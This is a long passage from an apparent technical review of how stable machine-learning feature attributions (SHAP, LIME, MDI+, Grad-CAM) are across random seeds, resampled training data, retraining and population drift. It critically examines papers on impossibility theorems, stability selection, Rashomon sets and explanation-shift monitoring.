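The reversed signs in the neural network may not reflect a change in its predictions. SHAP explained the network's raw output for one class, while LIME explained the probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the raw outputs for the two classes, so two networks can predict the same probabilities with different raw outputs, and the SHAP scores for those outputs can have opposite signs.

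The boosted trees appear much more stable here than in the breast cancer experiment, partly because the two studies measure different things. Bensmail compares whole lists of feature scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and −1 when they are exact opposites. For the boosted trees, the similarity between SHAP lists averaged 0.984. If two of the 1,000 genes have scores of 0.101 and 0.100 and swap ranks, the cosine similarity barely changes, but Caraker and colleagues would count a flip. A model's broad explanation can therefore stay nearly the same after retraining even when features with similar scores change order.

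Correlation between genes may also explain why the lists varied with the penalty. When Bensmail replaced the genes with uncorrelated combinations of them, the explanations formed a single group. The replacement also discarded much of the data, so Bensmail treats the result as consistent with correlation being the cause, but not as proof.

### An impossibility argument

*The Attribution Impossibility* is a preprint by three independent researchers. Its central theorem generalises the example of the two credit agencies. Caraker and colleagues consider rankings with three properties:

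1. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution gives the first a higher score.
2. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
3. It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The theorem adds one premise, that two of the models rank some pair of features in opposite orders. No ranking can then be complete, stable and faithful. Suppose a complete ranking puts $a$ above $b$. Because it is stable, it also applies to the model $2b$, where $b$ has the higher score and a faithful ranking would have to put $b$ above $a$. If the ranking instead puts $b$ above $a$, the same contradiction arises with $2a$.

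The argument is valid and uses nothing specific to SHAP. It would apply equally to two thermometers that disagree about which of two rooms is warmer. The proof doesn't use the models' equal accuracy either, which matters only for the theorem's relevance, since a conflict between a good model and a useless one would not be a concern. Caraker and colleagues used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical deductions, to confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. Whether a particular training procedure produces models with opposite orders is an empirical question.

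Caraker and colleagues argue that if two features play exactly interchangeable roles in the population, and the training procedure treats them alike, then each must be equally likely to rank above the other. This also requires that the two scores almost never tie, for which they give only an informal argument. Correlation alone does not make the two orders equally likely, and real features are seldom interchangeable. In data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age always ranked higher because its contribution was about three times as large. None of the correlated pairs in that dataset was unstable.

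The premise can also fail because training always produces the same model, as it did for logistic regression with a fixed penalty and for XGBoost without sampling.

When the premise does hold, an analyst has to give up stability, faithfulness or completeness. Explaining only the model at hand gives up stability. Always listing $a$ before $b$ alphabetically is stable and complete, but it is unfaithful to $2b$. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over many models and reporting a tie, which gives up completeness.

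### Bounds that need further assumptions

Caraker and colleagues also calculate how unequal the scores of two correlated features become. For boosted trees and a correlation of $\rho$, they give the ratio between the scores of the feature chosen first and the other one as

$$\frac{\phi_{\text{first}}}{\phi_{\text{other}}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The formula assumes that the first feature accounts for all the variance the two share, leaving the other with a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of its original variance. It also assumes that a feature's score is proportional to the number of splits that use it. Caraker and colleagues compared the predicted ratio with the ratio of split counts in simulated data.

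| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Trees with one split | Trees of depth 3 | Trees of depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

The prediction fails at high correlations, where it matters most. One reason is that a single split of a normally distributed feature captures only $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of its variance. Correcting for this changes the ratio to $1/(1-0.64\rho^2)$, which fits single-split trees much better. But this ratio never exceeds about 2.75, so the claim that the imbalance grows without limit applies only to the idealised version.

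Caraker and colleagues' result for Lasso is wrong in general. They write that Lasso keeps exactly one feature from any correlated group, which would make the ratio infinite at any positive correlation. But if the outcome is $x_1+x_2$ and the two features have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, Lasso with plenty of data and a moderate penalty gives both the same weight, so the ratio is 1.

Their simulations also do not show how much two effects must differ before their order becomes stable. For a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, the flip rate is 48% in one table and zero in another. These problems do not affect the central theorem, which does not use the bounds.

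### The survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the seed. Each tree used 80% of the rows and 80% of the columns. They ranked the features by average absolute SHAP score and compared the order of each pair with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for any such pair, the less common order occurred in more than 10% of the models, meaning at least three of the 20. By this definition, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable.

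They write in their introduction that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets, but the survey did not measure this. One pair of features near the bottom of a ranking is enough for a dataset to count, even if the top feature never changes. Datasets with many features are also very likely to qualify because they contain so many pairs. The share that qualified was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

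Chance can also make a dataset count as unstable when no pair's true reversal rate exceeds the threshold. Suppose a dataset has 20 unrelated pairs, each with a 5% probability of reversing in any one model. A given pair then has about a 7.5% probability of reversing in at least three of 20 models. The probability that at least one pair does so, making the dataset count as unstable, is about 79%.

Caraker and colleagues nevertheless describe 68% as a conservative lower bound, because a comparison of 20 models can miss an unstable pair. They give the probability of detecting one as about 60% in one passage and 32% in another, and neither figure accounts for false alarms across many pairs. The survey does show that some reordering among correlated features is common, but because the rankings were global, it doesn't show how often this changes the reasons given to an applicant.

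### The claim about fairness audits

Caraker and colleagues apply the theorem to audits meant to detect proxies for a protected attribute such as race. They argue that if a proxy is correlated with a legitimate feature and about equally important, the proxy ranks higher in half of all training runs, so the result of a SHAP audit of a single model depends on chance.

Each feature ranks higher in exactly half of runs only if the two are interchangeable. The theorem's weaker condition allows their average scores to differ by a multiple of the noise. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, that difference can be up to 1.64 standard deviations. If the noise is normal, a proxy whose average score is higher by that much would rank higher in 95% of runs.

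The random seed changes how much the model relies on the protected attribute. This is the larger difficulty with Caraker and colleagues' claim that the audit's conclusion depends on the seed and not on the model's actual reliance. Suppose that $a$ is now a neighbourhood score that tracks race, $b$ is an income score, and the two always match. The model $2a$ uses the neighbourhood score and $2b$ does not. An auditor who flags $2a$ and clears $2b$ has described both correctly, and a second auditor who runs exact SHAP on the same model with the same settings will agree.

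Both models give every applicant the same risk, so they refuse the same people, and the auditor can't conclude that $2b$ treats people better. A lender could retrain until the neighbourhood score dropped down the list and pass the audit without changing any decisions. Comparing refusal rates between groups would show no change.

### Correct for its own model

The scores (2, 0) are right for $2a$, and the scores (0, 2) are right for $2b$. Caraker and colleagues write that SHAP correctly computes the values for each model, but they don't accept that this means nothing has gone wrong.

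The reply is sufficient when the question is about the model in use. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) distinguishes a training procedure, which has a distribution of possible outputs for each person, from the model a developer picks, which gives each person a fixed score. If a lender used $2a$ to refuse someone, the existence of $2b$ does not make the explanation of that refusal false. Telling the applicant that both agencies' scores counted equally would be misleading, because correcting an error at the second agency would not have changed the result.

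The reply does not help a researcher who wants to learn about the world. In Bensmail's experiment, LIME ranked the gene HMGCS2 in its top 50 in 73 of 100 splits when the penalty was strong and in none when it was weak. Both sets of rankings may describe their own models correctly, but the gene's role in cancer does not depend on the penalty. Likewise, no attribution for $2a$ can show that the first agency's data are more informative, because nothing in the records distinguishes the two agencies.

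The explanation for a decision can change when a model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used. The data were artificial, and comparing more models gives each applicant's main reason more chances to change, but a lender who retrains regularly faces the same problem.

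Suppose the first agency has overstated an applicant's debt score by one point. Correcting the error lowers the risk by 2 under $2a$, by 1 under $a+b$ and not at all under $2b$. If the lender retrains the model before the applicant reapplies, advice that was accurate on the day of the refusal may no longer help. A lender who wants the advice to last has to check it against the other models that retraining could produce.

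## Resampling the training data

Resampling tests how much a feature ranking depends on which cases happened to enter the training data, which the seed experiments in the previous section kept fixed. A lender's records, for example, are only a sample of the people who might have applied. If other people had applied in the same years, the same training program might have produced a model that ranks the features differently. The lender can't collect its records again, but it can imitate the effect by drawing new datasets from the records it has.

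### From one dataset to many rankings

Researchers mostly use resampling to test global importance, in four steps:

1. Draw $n$ rows with replacement from the $n$ training rows (a bootstrap sample), or draw fewer than $n$ without replacement (a subsample).
2. Train the model on the drawn rows, repeating any choice of settings or features that depended on the data.
3. Compute the global importance of every feature and rank the features.
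4. Repeat this $B$ times and summarise the rankings.

Let $T_b$ be the set of the top $k$ features in refit $b$. The selection frequency of feature $i$ and the mean pairwise overlap are

$$\hat\Pi_i=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf 1\{i\in T_b\},\qquad \bar O=\frac{2}{B(B-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

The table shows invented ranks for a lender's model with six features, two of which are debt scores from different credit agencies. The last column gives the number of refits in which a feature ranked in the top three.

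| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Debt score, agency A | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Debt score, agency B | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Income | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Loan amount | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
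| Years at address | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

A feature that appears in $c$ lists is shared by $c(c-1)/2$ pairs of lists. Adding these counts over all six features gives 94 matches across the 45 pairs, so the mean overlap is $94/(45\times3)=0.70$. Random lists of three out of six features would have a mean overlap of 0.50.

Nogueira and colleagues proposed a measure that corrects for chance. As *FSDEM* (2024) explains, it depends on the number of features $d$, the average list length $\bar k$, and the sample variance $s_i^2$ of whether a list includes feature $i$:

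$$\hat\Phi=1-\frac{\frac1d\sum_i s_i^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)}$$

The measure is 1 when all lists are identical and averages 0 for random lists. If every list has the same length, it equals $(\bar O-k/d)/(1-k/d)$, which is 0.39 for the table. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020) counts at least 16 proposed stability measures and reports that only this one has all five properties that Nogueira and colleagues consider desirable.

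### How much the resamples share

A bootstrap sample omits a given row with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37%, so it contains about 63% of the distinct rows and fills the remaining places with duplicates. A lender with 1,000 records therefore trains each refit on about 632 different borrowers, and a flexible model may vary more than it would with 1,000 different borrowers. Duplicates also distort cross-validation inside a refit, because copies of the same borrower can appear in both the training and test folds.

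Two random 70% subsamples of a dataset share 70% of their rows on average, so their explanations agree more than those from two fresh datasets would. If a feature's importance behaves like an average over rows, the difference in importance between the two subsamples has 30% of the variance of the difference between two fresh datasets of the same size.

This can make an arbitrary order look fairly stable. Suppose two features are equally important in the population and the errors are normally distributed. Two fresh datasets would rank the features in the same order half the time. Two 70% subsamples would do so with probability

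$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin 0.7}{\pi}\approx0.75$$

Two bootstrap samples, or two subsamples of half the data, would agree about 67% of the time.

Ideally, an analyst would compare explanations from models trained on fresh datasets from the same population. A substitute is to split the records into two halves, train a model on each, and compare the two feature rankings. If the rows are independent of one another, so are the halves, but each model trains on only half the data.

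### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned selection frequency into a method for choosing features. They drew many random subsamples, each containing half the data, and ran a selection procedure such as Lasso on each over a range of penalties. A feature counts as stable if its selection frequency reaches a cutoff for at least one penalty. They chose half the data because these subsamples behave much like bootstrap samples but take less computation.

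Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the method on 115 samples of a bacterium, using the activity of 4,088 genes to predict its production of vitamin B2. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which broke any link between the shuffled genes and vitamin production. With ordinary Lasso, three of the six intact genes could not be distinguished from the shuffled ones, and the model chosen by cross-validation included 14 shuffled genes. With selection frequency, at least four of the six could be distinguished, and all six could when the researchers also randomised the penalties on individual genes.

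They also bound the expected number $V$ of selected features that have no real effect. If the procedure picks $q$ of $p$ features on average and the cutoff is $\pi$, with $\pi$ above ½, then

$$\mathbb E(V)\le\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

With 4,088 genes and an average of 57 selected per subsample, the bound is about one false selection at a cutoff of 0.9 and about four at a cutoff of 0.6. The bound assumes that the procedure does no worse than random guessing and that all irrelevant features are interchangeable in how often it picks them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the second assumption is stronger than one would like. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), Shah and Samworth later derived bounds that need neither assumption.

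The bound can be useless when there are few features. With top-three lists from the lender's six features and a cutoff of 0.8, it allows up to 2.5 false selections, which is more than the two features that reach the cutoff.

### Correlated features split the frequency

Those two features are missed payments and income. Each of the two debt scores reaches the top three in only five of the ten refits, so stability selection would discard both. Yet one of them is in the top three in every refit, and one of them ranks first in seven.

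Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, analyse this problem for Lasso. Suppose a hidden quantity affects the outcome and the data contain $m$ equally good proxies for it. If Lasso tends to pick one proxy at random in each subsample, it selects each proxy in about $1/m$ of the subsamples. They prove that Lasso behaves this way in a simple case with two proxies whose correlation approaches 1. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, Lasso could keep both features.

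One simulation had 200 cases, each with ten proxies for a hidden quantity, ten features with weak effects and 80 irrelevant features. Each proxy had a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden quantity and would have been the best single feature for prediction. Many of the weak features were still selected more often than the proxies.

Their remedy is to count how often a subsample selects at least one feature from a correlated cluster. For the lender's two debt scores, this frequency is 100%. Treating them as one feature raises the overlap from 0.70 to 0.88 and Nogueira and colleagues' measure from 0.39 to 0.70. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares measures that instead count different but similar features in two lists as partial agreement.

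Large clusters need their own reference level, though, because a cluster of ten features out of 100 would have at least one member in 67% of random top-ten lists. Faletto and Bien extend the error bounds of stability selection to clusters, but they point out that a selection frequency from half-size subsamples estimates how often the procedure would select a feature with $n/2$ rows, not $n$.

### A benchmark of 14 importance methods

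Gan and colleagues examined how resampling affects global importance under 14 kinds of importance method, using 13 classification and 13 regression datasets. Six of the methods were built into models such as Lasso, random forests and XGBoost, and six scored the inputs of neural networks, including integrated gradients and plain gradients. The other two, permutation importance and Shapley values, can be applied to any model. They randomly split each dataset 100 times into 70% for training and 30% for testing. Their main measure of stability was average overlap, which works like rank-biased overlap but weights the first ten depths equally and ignores the rest.

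No method was the most stable on every dataset. The random forest's own importance scores and permutation importance with a random forest were the most stable on average, while Shapley values and the neural network methods were the least stable. The same method also performed very differently on similar kinds of data. Logistic regression with a squared penalty scored 0.81 on gene activity in tumours but 0.22 on DNase sequencing data, although both datasets have more features than cases.

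On the DNase data, permutation importance with a random forest scored above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. Gan and colleagues do not explain this gap. It could be an artefact of ties. With so many features, shuffling any one of them may not change the forest's accuracy, which would give it a score of zero. If most scores are zero, software that breaks ties by column order will list many of the same features every time.

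The averages are also hard to compare across datasets because the overlap expected by chance depends on the number of features. Random rankings of $d$ features, with $d$ at least 10, have an expected average overlap of $5.5/d$, which is 0.34 for a dataset of dried beans with 16 features and almost zero for the tumour data with 13,244. Gan and colleagues found regression more stable than classification, but three of the four regression datasets they single out have 13 features or fewer, which raises the overlap expected by chance.

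They conclude that importance rankings are notably less stable than predictions. In one comparison, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes with a straight boundary) gave the same prediction for 91.7% of test cases, but the average overlap of their rankings was only 0.34. But these numbers are not on the same scale, because two classifiers that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of cases, while two rankings can have almost nothing in common. The measure of prediction stability across splits has a similar problem, because it can't fall below 0.5 when there are two classes.

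Accuracy did not predict stability either. After correction for multiple tests, the two were significantly associated on only two classification and two regression datasets, and for none of the methods. The results for each method varied widely between datasets, so a moderate association could have gone undetected. In regression, all the methods had positive slopes. The study supports the narrower conclusion that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

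The low stability of Shapley values may be partly due to how Gan and colleagues combined local scores, since they do not mention taking absolute values first. For a linear model explained against its own training data, the signed SHAP scores $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ sum to zero for every feature, so a ranking of these sums would be meaningless. Gan and colleagues also trained the classification neural networks for only two passes through the data, so incomplete training may explain some of the networks' instability.

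Gan and colleagues excluded LIME and also text and image data, so their results do not cover saliency maps for photographs. They also stopped any method that needed more than 12 hours for one repeat. Permutation importance and Shapley values are therefore missing for some of the larger datasets.

### Making the importance measure more stable

Random forests usually come with an importance score called mean decrease in impurity (MDI), which adds up how much the splits on a feature reduce the prediction error. Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023) show in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* that for a single tree, a feature's MDI is proportional to an $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the splits on that feature explain. The calculation uses the same rows that trained the tree, so splits that fit noise also raise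 a feature's score.

Their replacement, MDI+, turns every split in a tree into a variable, adds the original features, and fits a linear model with a penalty on the weights. To score a feature, it sets all variables from other features to their averages, predicts each case with a model fitted without that case, and measures the accuracy of these predictions.

In one simulation with 250 cases, six relevant features belonged to a group of 50 correlated ones, and another 50 features were independent and irrelevant. When the relevant features explained only 10% of the variance and the correlations were high, MDI and SHAP for trees ranked the independent features above the relevant ones. The forest had divided its splits among the correlated features, much as Lasso divides selection frequency among proxies. MDI+ ranked the relevant features first.

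Agarwal and colleagues also used the activity of 5,000 genes to predict how 472 cancer cell lines respond to 24 drugs. They repeated the analysis on 32 random splits, training on 80% of the data each time. For 22 drugs, MDI+ put fewer different genes in the top ten across the splits than any other method. For all 24, it had the most genes that made the top ten in every split. Permutation importance was much less stable than most other methods, in contrast to its high average in Gan and colleagues' benchmark.

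The splits shared 80% of their training rows on average, which raises the apparent stability of every method. Agarwal and colleagues also checked MDI+ against previously known gene predictors, and it ranked all but one of them in the top five for the corresponding drugs.

One way to choose the settings for MDI+ is to discard any version that predicts worse than an ordinary random forest, then keep the one with the most stable feature rankings. But this stability comparison resamples the fitted trees, not the rows of training data, so it mostly shows whether the forest has enough trees. *Local MDI+* (2025) extends the MDI+ scores to individual predictions.

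### Many models for every resample

MDI+ still describes one forest at a time. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) aim to account for both resampling and model multiplicity. For each bootstrap sample, they find every model of a given type whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, a collection known as the Rashomon set.

Even the set of good models changes when the data are resampled. In 500 bootstrap samples from one dataset of 124 cases, the set ranged in size from ten models to more than ten thousand. In one sample, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the set, so some good models did not rely on it. In another, its importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggested that every good model relied on it.

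They therefore average over samples. If $R_b$ is the set for sample $b$ and $\phi_j(f)$ is the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$ on that sample, the estimated distribution is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{RID}}_j(t)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\{f\in R_b:\phi_j(f)\le t\}|}{|R_b|}$$

Every bootstrap sample has equal weight, whether its set contains ten models or ten thousand. For any given $t$, 738 samples are enough to bring the estimate within 0.05 of its value for unlimited resampling, with 95% confidence. This guarantee concerns only the number of resamples and does not show that the original data represent the population.

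Donnelly and colleagues tested this link to the population with four simulated processes whose true importance scores they could calculate. Intervals based on one training set contained the scores from new datasets about 95% of the time. Each competing method missed almost all of these scores for at least one feature. They also compared intervals from 50 independent datasets. On noisy data, their median Jaccard similarity was 0.69, compared with less than 0.55 for methods that used many models but no resampling. Wide intervals overlap more easily, so the first test is more informative.

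They then applied the method to cells infected with HIV. The gene LINC00486 had a positive importance with a probability of 78.4%, the highest of the 100 variables they tested, and they suggest studying it further. But the cells came from only two donors, so resampling cells shows only how the result might change with other cells from these two people, not how it would change with other people. For the same reason, a lender whose borrowers have several loans each should resample borrowers rather than loans.

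Software can compute the full set of near-optimal models for only a few types of model, such as small decision trees and linear models. The link to the population also depends on the assumption that models with similar losses have similar importance scores. This assumption fails in the example of two credit agencies whose scores always match, because the models $2a$ and $2b$ have the same loss but opposite importance rankings.

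### Resampling in credit scoring

A mistake costs more on some loans than on others, and some lenders train cost-sensitive models to account for this. In *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit compared these models with ordinary classifiers on four public datasets. They measured how much SHAP and LIME importance rankings varied, and used resampling to change the class balance. The cost-sensitive models saved money, but their explanations were significantly less stable, especially when the classes were very unequal in size.

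One plausible reason is that a few expensive loans dominate the training. If ten of 1,000 loans have a weight of 100 and the rest a weight of 1, a weighted average over all 1,000 varies about as much as an ordinary average over 39 loans. In that case, the instability would come from too little information about the most heavily weighted loans, and a better explainer would not remove it. Changing the class balance also changes the population the model learns from, so these experiments measure more than sampling variation.

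### When a wide spread is correct

Running the explainer several times on each refit lets an analyst separate explainer noise from differences between models. Suppose a feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs on the same model and 0.05 over all runs and refits. Explainer noise then accounts for $(0.01/0.05)^2$, or 4%, of the variance. The other 96% comes from differences between the models, and more computation for SHAP or LIME would not reduce it.

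A wide spread of feature rankings across resamples may be the right answer for a researcher who wants to know which features matter in the population. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) warns that researchers who each analyse a single model can reach different conclusions from identical data. Reporting the spread would show these researchers that the data support several conclusions. A narrow spread can still be wrong, because a biased measure such as MDI can give nearly the same wrong ranking on every resample.

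Adding data narrows the spread only if the new data contain the missing information. If one debt score predicts default slightly better than the other, data on enough additional borrowers will show which one. If the two scores match for every borrower in the data, the lender would need to find borrowers on whom the agencies disagree.

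## Updating the model or applying it to a changed population

Resampling simulates other records that a lender might have collected from the same population. Over the years, however, the population changes, and lenders update their models in response. Explanation drift is a change in attributions after a model is updated or applied to a changed population. Some drift is desirable, because explanations should change when a model learns something new.

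### Three sources of drift in one score

In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is $w(x-\mu)$. New parameters change the weight $w$, new inputs change the applicant's value $x$, and new background data change the mean $\mu$.

| What changes | Weight | Input | Background mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Background | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Input | 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Weight | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
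| Input and background | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| All three | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

When only the background mean rises, from 3 to 4, the score halves even though the model and the applicant are the same, because the applicant is now closer to the background mean. When the applicant's value rises along with everyone else's, the score stays at 4, so an analyst who refreshes the background every month will not notice that the population has changed.

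An analyst can change one thing at a time to measure what each contributes, but the measured contributions depend on the order of the changes. Changing the background lowers the score by 2 if done before changing the weight, and by 3 if done after. Keeping one background for all comparisons and stating which one is simpler.

### What retraining alone would have done

A test for drift in explanations needs a control, which is the change produced by retraining on the same data. Suppose the top-five feature lists of a lender's January and June models have an overlap of 0.70. If retraining the January model on its own data with a new seed also gives an overlap of 0.70, there is no sign that the newer data mattered, but if it gives 0.95, the newer data probably did matter. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) describes a suitable measurement, which compares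 the feature rankings of 20 replications of each model, in all 190 pairs, by rank correlation and by the Jaccard similarity of the top five.

Companies regularly retrain their large recommendation models. *Intelligent Embedding Pruning for Large-Scale Recommendation Models* (2026) uses sampled Shapley values to rank the features of three such models and compares the rankings across retraining intervals.

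| Model | Rank correlation of the top 100, one month | Two months | Change in the top 100, one month | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 9.5% | 21.2% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 11.8% | 34.1% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 8.9% | 20.5% |

The two-month comparison partly controls for noise. Noise from sampling and random seeds should reduce agreement about equally at one month and at two, so the further decline at two months probably comes from newer data. This reasoning fails if each version continues training from the previous one, because random differences could then accumulate too.

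Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, tested separately how new inputs and new parameters change a model's explanations, using a 21-month audit of synthetic card transactions. In one design, Wu trained a boosted-tree model on the first three months, kept it fixed, and explained its predictions for each later month. In the other, Wu retrained the model every month on all the data so far. The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the importance scores of consecutive months, where 0 means the scores are identical.

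| Transactions | Fixed model | Retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| Highest-scoring 1% | 0.043 | 0.061 |
| Fraud | 0.057 | 0.074 |

For all transactions, retraining tripled the movement. Some of the increase may come from randomness in training, since each tree used a random 80% of the rows and columns, and the study did not include repeated training on the same months to measure this effect.

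Wu warns that explanations for fraud cases can shift while explanations across all transactions look stable. Part of this difference comes from sample size, because each month had only 258 to 592 fraud cases, while the sample of all transactions had 2,000. When Wu increased the latter sample from 1,000 to 5,000, the distance fell from 0.017 to 0.009, almost as fast as it would from sampling noise alone. Extending that trend down to 400 transactions gives a distance of about 0.027. At similar sample sizes, the distance for fraud cases is therefore closer to two times the distance for all transactions than to five times.

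### Chest X-ray networks before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning updates a network by continuing its training from the existing weights. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, studied its effect on three networks that had been trained on ordinary photographs. They fine-tuned the networks to classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. They trained only the final classification layer for ten epochs (passes through the training data), then every layer for ten more. They compared the saliency maps from epoch 8 with those from epoch 19, using the 2,430 of the 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both points.

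They made the maps with two variants of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ weights feature maps using higher-order derivatives, and LayerCAM weights each cell of a feature map by its own derivative. They scaled each map to the range 0 to 1, kept the region above 0.2, and computed the IoU between the regions from before and after fine-tuning.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
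| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3's maps stayed the most similar under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201's did under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim that a network has stable explanations is unjustified unless it names the explainer. They also want medical device makers to specify the explainer when applying for approval.

The reversal depends heavily on tuberculosis, which makes up 4% of the test images but 53% of the result because the averages give rare classes more weight. Without tuberculosis, and with the other weights kept in proportion, DenseNet201 leads under both explainers, though only by about 0.01 under LayerCAM. Within single classes, the order of the two networks reverses only for pneumonia. In an unweighted comparison, InceptionV3 still leads under LayerCAM, but by 0.019, an effect that Elangovan and Ting class as negligible.

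Ranking the models by the correlation between their maps before and after gives yet another order. Under LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the lowest correlation (0.22) despite having the highest IoU, and ResNet50V2 had the highest correlation (0.40) despite having the lowest IoU. Large highlighted regions could produce this pattern, since two unrelated regions that each cover 87% of an image have an IoU of about 0.77.

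The networks also became better classifiers between the two epochs. InceptionV3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.767 to 0.965, while DenseNet201's rose only from 0.935 to 0.941. Keeping only correctly classified images does not remove this difference, because after more training a network can reach the same correct answer from more relevant features. Elangovan and Ting report no second fine-tuning run with a different seed, so their results cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from chance.

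The study covers two related explainers, three networks and one task, so it can't establish which architectures have stable explanations. Elangovan and Ting hypothesize that DenseNet201's dense connections make its maps steadier. Their narrower advice to name the explainer is sound, since InceptionV3's score differs by 0.13 between two closely related methods.

### Training models whose top features last

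If updating a model changes its explanations, the advice an applicant received with a refusal may stop helping. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) looked for training choices that make this less likely.

Their analysis first limits how far the model's parameters $\theta$ can move:

$$\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|\le\sqrt{\frac{L\,D}{\gamma}}+C$$

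Here $D$ is the distance between the old and new training data, $L$ is how strongly the old model responds to changes in its input, $\gamma$ is the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and $C$ is a constant expected to be small. The change in the gradients is at most the change in the parameters times a second factor. For a network with one hidden layer, this factor is at most a quantity that grows with the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function. More weight decay and a smoother activation function such as softplus should therefore reduce drift. The derivation assumes that training always finds a single best solution for a given dataset, which is often untrue for real neural networks.

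Meyer and colleagues tested the idea on small neural networks. They used data on life expectancy by country and updated it by adding records from 2012 onwards. They also used HELOC, a set of 9,871 credit applications, and simulated an update by adding random noise. They started both versions of each network from the same random weights, because different starting weights would have changed the attributions by themselves. A lender who draws new starting weights could therefore see the attributions change more. The table shows the share of the top five features that stayed in the top five with the same sign.

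| Explainer | Life expectancy | HELOC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.94 | 0.94 |

On HELOC, all five features and their signs matched for 90% of cases under SmoothGrad, 9% under KernelSHAP and 1% under plain gradients. The LIME and KernelSHAP figures include noise from the explainers themselves, and Meyer and colleagues attribute most of LIME's instability to the number of samples.

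On the life expectancy data, raising weight decay from 0 to 0.01 cut the average change in the gradients from 0.295 to 0.003, while test accuracy stayed between 92% and 94%. But the share of matching top features rose only from 0.63 to 0.73. Much of the hundredfold reduction probably came from smaller gradients, which leave less room for absolute change, rather than from more similar rankings.

They also recommend fine-tuning a model instead of retraining it from scratch. In one comparison, retraining moved the parameters more than twice as far as fine-tuning did (3.50 against 1.53), but changed the gradients only slightly more (0.150 against 0.122). Results for tree-based models were mixed. For example, stronger regularisation made SHAP explanations of XGBoost more stable but had no predictable effect on LIME.

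### Explanation shift as a warning signal

A lender may wait years to learn whether new borrowers repay, so it needs other signs that its model is operating in unfamiliar conditions. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, propose monitoring the SHAP scores of a fixed model. They compute scores for held-out data from the training population and for new data, then train a second classifier to tell the two sets of scores apart. If this classifier does no better than guessing, the model is using the new data much as it used the old. If it succeeds, its coefficients indicate which features have shifted.

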